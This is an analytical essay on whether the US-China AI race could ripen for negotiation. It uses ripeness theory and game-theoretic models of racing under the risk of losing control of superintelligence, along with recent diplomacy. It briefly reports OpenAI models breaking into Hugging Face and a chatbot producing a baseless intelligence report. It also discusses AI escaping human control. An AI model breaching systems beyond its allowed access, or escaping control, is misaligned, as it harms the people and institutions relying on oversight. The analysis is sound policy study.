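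If Chinese leaders are mainly interested in diffusion, they may not believe in a winner-take-all prize. They would then be competing in a different race rather than deadlocked, and they have good reason to think they can win it because Chinese industry is large and Chinese open-weight models are cheap. They would give up less by accepting limits on superintelligence than a government that wanted to build it, and they might even welcome such limits if they were confident that Americans would obey them.

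That kind of confidence is scarce. A weaker power has reason to suspect that a stronger one proposes limits to stay stronger. In August 2025 China's foreign ministry said it was "neither reasonable nor realistic" to expect China to join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are much larger. The same worry has come up over AI. Huxiu reports that China insists on equal treatment in the new alert system, partly so that Washington cannot decide alone what counts as a serious threat to national security.

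Chinese officials speak more favorably than American ones about a way out of the competition. In May 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together on the technology's development and governance. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But calling for cooperation is easy, and a country that is behind would gain more from a general easing of the competition than the country that is ahead.

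| Zartman's indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Mostly fear of falling behind | Yes, blamed on American restrictions |
| Impasse | No | No |
| Inability to bear further escalation | No | No |
| A way out | For accidents and misuse | For accidents, misuse and shared rules |

On this evidence, neither government perceives a mutually hurting stalemate. The two middle rows are the most important, because a party that doesn't feel blocked doesn't need a way out, however much it is suffering. Private doubts could be greater than public ones, but both governments' actions also suggest that they still think they can withstand further escalation. Washington tightened its chip controls just before a friendly summit. In June, Beijing put ten American organisations, including two rare-earth companies, on an export control list and barred 46 American companies from government purchases.

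### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The governments have talked about AI anyway. Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held them in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese raised American restrictions. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which was the most concrete result of US-China diplomacy on AI under Biden.

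AI returned to the agenda at Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The delegations discussed guardrails and planned a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that Bessent said keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead. After the summit, the two countries agreed to hold government talks on AI.

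On 18 September, according to Huxiu, CNN reported that intelligence analysts in the US special operations command had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had gathered to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and realised that it was baseless.

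Two days after CNN's story, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spent eight hours in New York with China's vice-premier He Lifeng. Huxiu suggests the near miss led to the alert channel, but neither government has linked the two, and the presidents had already agreed to AI talks in May. The incident may have made the case for a channel easier to understand without causing it.

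Qin (2026) reports in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* that the New York meeting included the first AI dialogue under US-China trade consultations. Greer said chip export controls were not on the agenda. American agencies had just accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models through distillation, but China took part in the talks as planned.

When Xi visited Washington later that week, the presidents agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the Chinese state news agency still called it artificial intelligence (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). The difference could become important because no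 one can write a limit on something that the parties haven't defined. Trump said that he and Xi talked about superintelligence in Shenzhen without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance.

Both governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, described three possible topics. The officials could agree on how to grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They could settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. They could also bring more countries into the discussion. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had been too little time in September to deal with specific questions.

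It is unclear whether this round took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of what Bessent said on his return mentions a session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. If the officials met, they did not visibly settle any of the three topics.

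The presidents announced "minimum guardrails" at the summit. Bessent described something a little more definite, saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other forces. However, Xinhua reported only Xi's general point about human control, so the two governments may not have the same commitment in mind. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips remained open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

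### Managing risk while competing

Zartman's distinction between serious and tactical talks doesn't quite fit this record, because American and Chinese officials do seem to want a joint outcome. Neither country gains if a chatbot's mistake starts a battle at sea, or if a criminal gang uses a powerful model to attack banks in both countries. Officials can sincerely want to prevent such events and still intend to stay in the race.

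A better test is whether either government is willing "to give up a lot now in exchange for substantial concessions" instead of waiting for the other to give in. This is how the psychologist Dean Pruitt, whom Zartman quotes, describes a motivated party. The obvious American concession would be to relax chip controls, but Greer kept those off the agenda. China's might be to restrict the release of its most capable open-weight models, since Bessent regards Chinese models as dangerous and says people are using them in cyberattacks. Neither government has publicly offered this trade.

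The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions comes closest to a real sacrifice, because a force that waits for human approval may act more slowly than one that doesn't. But it covers only "major" operations, a word that each side can interpret for itself, and the announcements include no inspections. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He meant to reassure people that rivalry would not undermine the promise, but the promise also does little to restrict the rivalry.

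Both sides are therefore negotiating to manage risk while still trying to win. This is not unusual. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The line was worth having even though both countries kept building new weapons for decades.

Such talks might lead to a larger deal. Zartman suggests that negotiations held for their side effects can turn into negotiations to end a conflict, although he thinks this may require a sense of ripeness. Officials who meet regularly could at least notice sooner if the other side was losing confidence, and they would get practice in agreeing on definitions, which a larger deal would need. But the current talks have no mechanism for lowering either government's hope of winning, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip restrictions to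 test even the present goodwill.

### Who has to see the stalemate

So far "Washington" and "Beijing" have stood for many people who disagree. The political scientist Stephen Stedman studied such divisions in the negotiations that turned white-ruled Rhodesia into Zimbabwe. According to Zartman's summary of his 1991 study, some but not all of the parties must perceive a hurting stalemate, a party's patrons may perceive it on its behalf, and the military element within each party matters most.

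The 1979 Rhodesian talks at Lancaster House in London show how a patron can decide whether a party accepts a settlement. Robert Mugabe's guerrillas fought from bases in Mozambique. When Mugabe was inclined to reject the British terms, Mozambique's president, Samora Machel, pressed him to accept them because the war was damaging Mozambique. Mugabe still thought he could win by fighting, but he could not easily continue without those bases.

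Companies are the ones competing over frontier AI, and governments are in some ways their patrons. Washington can restrict who buys American chips and models, and can offer or withhold contracts, permits and electricity. Beijing has more direct control, because since 2023 it has required public AI services in China to be approved or registered. If both governments came to see a stalemate, they could press their companies to stop even if every chief executive still expected to win.

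Washington also depends on the AI companies, more than Machel depended on Mugabe. About two months after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Bessent presented one of the company's models as what would keep America ahead of China. A government that relies on a few companies for its lead will find it hard to restrain them, and will get much of its information about the race from people with an interest in continuing it.

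That makes the companies' technical leaders the nearest equivalent of Stedman's military element. In El Salvador, the government could not easily accept a stalemate while its officers insisted that they could win. A president whose AI advisers promised a decisive breakthrough with the next model would face the same difficulty. If the same advisers warned that no model would settle the contest, their warning would be hard to dismiss as weakness. The employees who petitioned for a way to slow down have not given that warning, because they wrote about danger and pressure without saying that winning was impossible.

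Productive talks also need what Zartman calls a valid spokesman for each side, a leader who can deliver its compliance. Trump can promise to share information about incidents, but private companies own most of it. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. In June Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Legislators who talk that way would be hard to win over to a compromise.

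The administration has its own divisions. Bessent has acknowledged differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, though he played them down after the Shenzhen summit and said that everyone followed Trump's instructions. If so, Trump's personal authority holds the American position together, and his term ends in January 2029. Xi faces no such deadline and far less open opposition. But in September, according to Huxiu, China had not made clear which of its officials would answer the alert line.

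Stedman also found that a new leader can recognize a stalemate that the previous one refused to see, even when nothing else has changed. The approaching catastrophe a leader sees may also come from a domestic rival rather than the enemy. An American president who feared losing an election over electricity prices and lost jobs might find an agreement with China attractive, largely regardless of the balance of AI power. At present, that pressure is weaker than the fear of looking soft on China.

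His most surprising finding is that the parties in Zimbabwe could all accept a settlement without giving up on victory, because each could hope to win the election it provided for. Most of them lost. Mugabe's party won 57 of the 80 seats reserved for black voters, and the party of Abel Muzorewa, who had been prime minister when the talks began, won three. A settlement can therefore let rivals keep competing by safer means.

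Something like this might be possible in AI, because the two countries have different strengths. American officials could expect to win a contest to sell chips and AI services to the world, and Chinese officials could expect to win a contest to use AI in industry. If both sides preferred those contests to a race for superintelligence, each could accept limits on the race and still expect to win. But in Zimbabwe the British could supervise a ceasefire and hold an election on a fixed date, and AI has no comparable event that both sides would accept as a fair test. Leaders who think superintelligence would decide every other contest would also not treat market share as a substitute for winning that race.

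### Why a treaty is hard to imagine

Even governments that had given up on winning would need to think a workable agreement was possible. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain why such an agreement is especially difficult to reach for technologies such as AI. Arms control requires enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspection can also expose unrelated secrets. A government will sign only if it can learn enough about its rival without revealing too much about itself.

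Whether it can depends on how easily an inspector can distinguish the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine a great deal to detect a violation. The more deeply the technology is integrated, the more they will learn about other things. Either problem can be manageable alone, but when a technology has both, inspections thorough enough to catch cheating are too intrusive to accept.

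Military AI is harder to monitor than missiles in silos, which have no civilian use and which satellites can count without revealing how they work. The same data centre can train a model to design medicines one month and to choose targets the next, and it looks the same from outside. To tell which it was doing, an inspector might have to see the training data, the code or the model itself. Companies most want to hide these from competitors, and governments fear a rival would steal them.

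This argument may not fully apply to a limit on frontier AI, because a limit that covers all very large training runs need not distinguish military from civilian uses. Inspectors could count advanced chips and measure how much computing a site does without reading anyone's code, which would put less secret information at risk. But each country would have to give up more, because the limit would rule out valuable civilian systems along with military ones. It would also miss progress that comes from better algorithms, which need no extra chips.

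The two governments already disagree about much easier matters. Yuyuan Tantian suggested that a country should face consequences if it fails to report an incident, but someone would have to establish that an incident had happened inside a foreign company's systems. Its hope of including more countries also conflicts with American policy. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A treaty with independent inspectors would be hard to reconcile with that position.

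Zartman's "way out" is only a belief that a solution can be found. Technical progress on inspection or a few years of honest reporting through the alert channel could encourage that belief. Greater pain from the competition would also help, since a government that badly wanted to stop competing would tolerate inspections it would reject today.

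## Whether a shared risk of catastrophe can replace a stalemate

Neither the two governments nor the leading companies think they are stuck. Ripeness theory supplies a short argument that they will not think so while they expect a decisive prize:

1. Rivals negotiate seriously only if each believes that it cannot win by escalating.
2. A competitor that expects the first superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, and thinks it could get there first, believes that it can win by escalating.
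3. Competitors who think this way will therefore not negotiate seriously about the race.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must dispute one of them. The first premise is Zartman's, and he knows of only a few exceptions to it. The second premise describes a competitor with some hope of finishing first. A laggard can believe the race is winner-take-all and be certain that somebody else will win. In that case, only the front-runner has a reason to refuse talks, although one refusal is enough to prevent them.

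The second premise also takes it for granted that whoever builds superintelligence first has won.

### A prize that could destroy the winner

If nobody can control a superintelligence, the state that builds it loses along with everyone else. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) denies that the competition is clearly an arms race, because going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists three dangers of racing: a rival could finish first, the race could start a war, or AI could escape human control. States know the first two dangers from earlier arms races, but the third is new because a state could bring it on itself by succeeding.

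How much the risk of losing control weakens the second premise depends on how likely the rivals think it is. If both were certain that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would see no way to escalate to victory by building one, even while their models improved every month. That would be a stalemate in Zartman's sense if it also hurt them. But a rival who puts the chance of losing control at 15% still sees an 85% chance that a superintelligence would be controllable. Such a rival can see a way to win and may reject it as too dangerous.

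This second state of mind is closer to Zartman's precipice than to his plateau, and in his theory a precipice adds urgency to a stalemate but doesn't replace one. AI rivals who accept a 15% risk face a precipice without a stalemate. Carrying on might still get them what they want, though it may not be worth the risk.

A shared risk of catastrophe can still make a deal possible. In an extension of the earlier bargaining example, two rivals each give themselves a 70% chance of finishing first and winning a prize worth 100. Both now also expect a 15% chance that the winner loses control, causing a loss of D for each of them. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.85 × 100 − 0.15D to each, or 59.5 − 0.15D. If a deal would avoid the catastrophe altogether, they can agree on a split when their minimum demands total no more than 100. This requires D to be at least about 63, which is less than the value of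 the prize. At a 5% risk, though, D would have to be at least 330.

So danger can make a deal possible even while both sides remain optimistic about winning. But whether they would seek one depends on what each expects the other to do.

### Three games

Two rivals can each race or hold back, which gives four possible outcomes. The games in the table differ in how a side ranks them.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Chicken |
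|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Race alone | Both hold back | Race alone |
| Second | Both hold back | Race alone | Both hold back |
| Third | Both race | Both race | Hold back alone |
| Worst | Hold back alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
| Best reply to a rival that races | Race | Race | Hold back |
| Best reply to a rival that holds back | Race | Hold back | Race |

A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides race and one in which both show restraint. An outcome is stable if neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. Both sides prefer restraint, but neither will choose it without some confidence that the other will do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is for both to race, while in chicken, the stable outcomes are those in which one side races and the other gives way.

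*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This is a reasonable way to sort scenarios, but it assumes an answer to the question at issue, because a capability race that endangers the winner may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

In chicken, a side does best by convincing its rival that it will never stop, whereas in a trust dilemma it does best by convincing the rival that it will stop if the rival does. A public vow to win no matter what is therefore useful in chicken but ruinous in a trust dilemma. Zartman describes ripening as a shift from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken, but in most of the formal work on AI, a growing risk of catastrophe turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

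### When both sides would rather hold back

The simplest of these models comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose an ordinary pace of development or a faster and less careful one. The first country to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the ordinary pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

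(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If c is larger than this gain, the countries are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that keeps to the ordinary pace while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of being first. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.2 × 80, or 16, before the cost.

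| Expected value for one country | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the ordinary pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 10 for each country, each would accelerate whatever the other did. If the loss is 30, each would rather keep to the ordinary pace as long as its rival did too. But if the rival accelerates, a country gains 16 by accelerating as well, whatever the size of the loss, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger. A mutual race therefore stays stable in this model however terrible the catastrophe.

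Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a shared risk of catastrophe can fail to deter rivals who are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would harm a competitor equally whether it or its rival caused it, so the harm cancels out when the competitor compares deploying with waiting. This creates a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off for it. A larger catastrophe widens this region instead of deterring deployment. Tan also argues that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because they leave the winner-take-all prize intact.

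Tan attributes his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. They study a choice that countries make before a race begins, while he studies one in which the rival accelerates by default. On that reading, shared danger might keep rivals from starting a race but could not get them to stop one already under way. This reasoning is sound if a competitor's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger, but it is weaker if the restrained competitor might still finish first with a safer system or if its restraint makes the rival less likely to race.

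Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. With the numbers above, a loss of 10 from catastrophe and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in a given round, mutual restraint becomes stable if countries earn at least 0.67 more per round at the ordinary pace than by accelerating. That bonus is small, but in practice accelerating probably earns more, because companies that release better models sooner tend to earn more. If a country that accelerated alone earned 1 more per round, the loss from catastrophe would have to exceed 25, instead of 16, before a country would hold back.

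*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, concerns how likely a catastrophe has to be before a side would choose not to build superintelligence. Suppose that winning safely has a value of G, losing control has a value of −D, and q is the chance of losing control. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A side that could build it alone expects to gain (1 − q)G − qD, so it would rather hold back once q is greater than G/(G + D). The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. The threshold is 50% only for a side that thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

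A commenter on the essay doubted that leaders would weigh things this way, because superintelligence could let an individual in power live almost indefinitely, which might make G enormous. The essay's formula still works if G is that large, but its conclusion that restraint is feasible at a low risk of catastrophe no longer holds.

According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and both are still building. This can be consistent, because in both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma, a company does best to race if its rival races. For the same reason, racing alone doesn't show which game the companies are in. Conditional offers are slightly better evidence. Anthropic has said it would pause if its rivals verifiably did so, as one would expect of a company in a trust dilemma. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals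 to believe such an offer.

### The danger in the racers' own assumptions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from what advocates of racing believe, that superintelligence could give a decisive advantage, and conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They argue that the more a government expects such an advantage, the more it should fear winning the race. A superintelligence that could overcome a nuclear-armed state would be a mortal threat to the state that built it if it got out of control. It would also have to improve extremely fast, or rivals would keep up, and control is thought to be hardest when improvement is very fast. Whoever controlled it at home, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country.

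Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used the same link to argue for racing. In a passage the 2026 essay quotes, he wrote that governments taking AGI seriously enough to worry about its safety would also realise that being months behind could mean "being permanently left behind". Both arguments plausibly assume that fear and ambition grow together. They differ over which grows faster, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Katzke and Futerman measure that.

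Katzke and Futerman show how a government that fears catastrophe might still race. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will choose the 10% risk. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would lead it to stop instead, without any change in the technology.

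They conclude that checks on such an agreement could be "far from perfect". In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, assuming their printed table is meant to match their definition of the game. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth much more than racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

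They are also optimistic about inspections, because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. This expectation is doubtful, because the companies now at the frontier train the models they sell and the forerunners of superintelligence in the same programmes.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though most of its analysis is more pessimistic. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual sabotage prevails over cooperation. "Wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the dilemma worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment.

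### How costly a catastrophe would have to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculate thresholds at which a state would prefer to pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means developing AI more slowly and completely safely, so one state still wins even if both pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, each state loses C. A winner that paused always keeps control, and a winner that raced keeps it with probability s, which is 0.85 in the model.

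The chance of winning depends on the front-runner's lead, Δ, and on a measure of uncertainty, σ. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when there is no lead. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. If σ is 0.2, B is 0.75, and racing while the rival pauses raises a 50% chance of winning to 68%.

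Let P be a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. It prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and it prefers to pause against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For two equal states in a winner-take-all race, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16. The table gives the expected value to one state at three costs, one below both thresholds, one between them and one above both.

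| Outcome for one state | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| It pauses alone | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

At a cost of 0.5, racing is better whatever the rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, and between equal states it is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 1, the states are in Trust, where each pauses if it expects the other to. At a cost of 3, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses even if the other races. With these values, no cost produces a game of Chicken between equal states, because the threshold for pausing alone is always higher than the threshold for pausing together.

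Safe Harmony is possible because one state's caution reduces the danger even when its rival is reckless. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, one reckless country is enough to cause the full harm, whereas in the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's recklessness matters, and a cautious state still has a 32% chance of winning against an equal rival that races. Tan's cancellation therefore does not hold in the second model. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether a cautious competitor would have a real chance of finishing first, and on whether its safe superintelligence could then protect everyone from a dangerous one that came later.

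A first threshold of 0.76 is surprisingly low. A state is already above it if it thinks human extinction would be at least as bad as winning would be good. As C rises, the confidence a state needs that its rival will pause falls quickly. In the table, a state with C = 1 should pause only if it is about 70% sure that its rival will, but at C = 2 a 6% chance is enough.

A smaller prize has a similar effect. If W is 0.7, so that the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to 0.23 and 1.22. Doubts about decisive strategic advantage and fears of catastrophe therefore reinforce each other. But a breakthrough that raises both hope and fear can make states less willing to pause. Suppose two states with W = 0.7 and C = 0.5 are willing to pause together, and a breakthrough then convinces them that the race is winner-take-all (W = 1) and that the cost of catastrophe is 0.7. Each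 would now rather race, despite being more afraid than before. This example illustrates Aschenbrenner's point. Katzke and Futerman would reply that C can keep rising after W reaches its maximum of 1.

### When one state is ahead

The thresholds change when the states are unequal. With a lead of 0.2 and the other values as before, the front-runner has a 73% chance of winning if both do the same thing. Because it is likely to win anyway, it will accept a mutual pause whatever the harm from a catastrophe (C). It will pause even against a racing laggard once C is above about 0.70. The laggard accepts a mutual pause only if C is above 1.57, and would pause against a racing front-runner only if C is above 3.63.

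| Cost of catastrophe | Front-runner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | Races | Races |
| 0.70 to 1.57 | Pauses | Races |
| Above 1.57 | Pauses | Pauses |

The middle row is the fourth world, Subversion. The front-runner slows down out of fear, and the laggard races, which increases its chance of winning from 27% to 44%. If a catastrophe were as bad as a safe win is good, two equal states could pause together, but this result shows that the same risk is not enough to stop a state that is behind.

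Rough equality thus helps in the model, as it does in ripeness theory. The model also implies that the country that is behind has to be more afraid than the leader before both will stop. American officials are more openly committed to winning, but in the model their lead means they would give up little in a mutual pause. If China's leaders wanted to build superintelligence first, they would have to fear it considerably more than the Americans do before both countries would stop. If they mainly want useful AI in factories and offices, W is low for them and they need much less persuading. But nobody can convert a lead of seven months, or seven times as much computing power, into a value of Δ, so the model can't be used to estimate how large the difference in fear would have to be.

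The results are also sensitive to σ. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the two thresholds for equal states in a winner-take-all race rise from 0.76 to 1.59 and from 2.16 to 8.86. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas. A higher σ actually means that a lead or a shortcut on safety affects the result less. At 0.1, a state that skips safety work against an equal, careful rival wins 82% of the time. When skipping safety work helps that much, unilateral restraint is attractive only to a state with an extreme fear of catastrophe.

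The model also leaves out anyone who thinks defeat is worse than catastrophe, because it assigns a safe loss a value of at least zero and loss of control a value of at most zero. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Greater fear of AI would restrain such officials only if it came to exceed their fear of the rival.

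### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Both states in the model know C and s and agree on their values. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the countries share an assessment of the risks. But experts disagree about them. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and the rest thought the risk was lower.

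Disagreement of this size can prevent a mutual pause. Suppose both states think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, and both expect the same gain in speed from racing, but one puts the risk of racing at 15% and the other at 5%. The more worried state would accept a mutual pause if the ratio of harm to benefit were above 0.76, so a ratio of 2 is more than enough. The less worried state would accept one only above 4.28, so it races. The more worried state then races too, even though it considers the race too dangerous, because it would pause alone only if the ratio were above 2.16.

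Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm is rising, citing public concern and government action as evidence. More than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. Polls found that majorities of Americans were worried about AI. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety that October, and 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks at the Bletchley Park summit the next month. Several governments later set up AI safety institutes.

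Yet most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and the American government has since changed direction. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in 2026 his Treasury secretary ranked the risk of China getting ahead above safety risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little sign that the administration cares whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend. The public is no less worried than before. According to the 2026 essay, 63% of Americans told the pollster Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly. But voters do not decide whether to race or pause, and the polls don't measure what Chinese leaders think. Xi has mentioned loss of control in a speech, which suggests he is interested in the subject but doesn't show how likely he thinks it is.

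### A harm that nobody has felt

Zartman's stalemates hurt because people are dying or money is running out. In the AI race, the rivals think they might lose control of AI, but they don't know when. Expected harm was enough in South Africa, but people there knew from experience what they feared, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss the idea as science fiction, which might at least make them less likely to start a war over it. The paper also compares AI with nuclear weapons, which have gone unused for so long that states behave as if deterrence could never fail.

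Zartman suggests that rivals might learn from a narrow escape. But after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company halted only part of its work and soon released its next family of models. That response fits Tan's prediction better than Zartman's, though one minor incident proves little about how governments would respond to a major one. OpenAI learned that a particular model was unsafe, but its reasons for wanting to be first had not changed.

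Even if fear brought rivals into talks, it would have to last. Zartman writes that the parties must go on perceiving ripeness throughout the talks, or they will drop out in the hope of winning after all. He also expects agreements that rest on pain alone to be unstable. To reach a lasting settlement, negotiators have to replace the pressure of a stalemate with a "mutually enticing opportunity", a future that both sides prefer to the conflict. For AI rivals this might be shared access to the benefits of a safe system. Fear alone could disappear suddenly, starting with one side, if that side's researchers announced that they had solved the control problem.

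### Danger as a reason to get there first

Pain can also stiffen resistance, as the American chip controls seem to have done in China. Zartman considers some resistance normal, because no one gives up at the first setback, but finds it more stubborn among the firmly committed, whom he calls true believers. In the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, Washington assumed that enough pressure would make Tehran negotiate. Tehran saw the pressure as proof that the Americans had not repented, and therefore as a reason to hold out. On Zartman's reading, less pain or some American admission of fault would have eased that resistance. He adds that true believers also have material needs and eventually give in, although it takes them longer.

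In those cases an enemy inflicted the pain deliberately. The danger of superintelligence threatens everyone, and no one deliberately inflicts it on a rival, so it might cause less resentment. But competitors can still blame each other for the danger. Companies and governments do something like this when they say they would slow down if the others did, and they can then easily conclude that the responsible course is to win.

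In June 2024, Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States compete fiercely, partly because it could "cash in" some of a healthy lead for safety work at the critical moment and then negotiate from strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that a government bent on dominance would stop to be careful once it was ahead. Another difficulty is that the leading American companies have recently led one another by only weeks or a few months, which would leave little time for safety work.

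The reasoning is still hard to dislodge because it can be rational for each side separately. Imagine two companies that each see a 10% chance of catastrophe if they build superintelligence and a 30% chance if their rival does. If both race with equal chances of winning, each puts the overall risk at 20%. If one drops out, it believes the risk rises to 30%. Each therefore thinks that racing makes the world safer, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason to keep racing rather than cooperate. Their mutual optimism is about safety rather than winning, and they cannot both be right that the other is more dangerous.

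Sharing safety methods, or evidence that both sides trusted about whose methods were safer, would weaken each side's belief that only it could be trusted to finish. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so rivals could share methods without a stalemate or a treaty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But sharing would also make racing safer, and so harder to stop. In the example of two equal states, a shared method that cut the risk of racing from 15% to 5% without slowing either state down would raise the cost at which they would agree to pause from 0.76 to 4.28.

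## How people and AI models behave in simulated AI races

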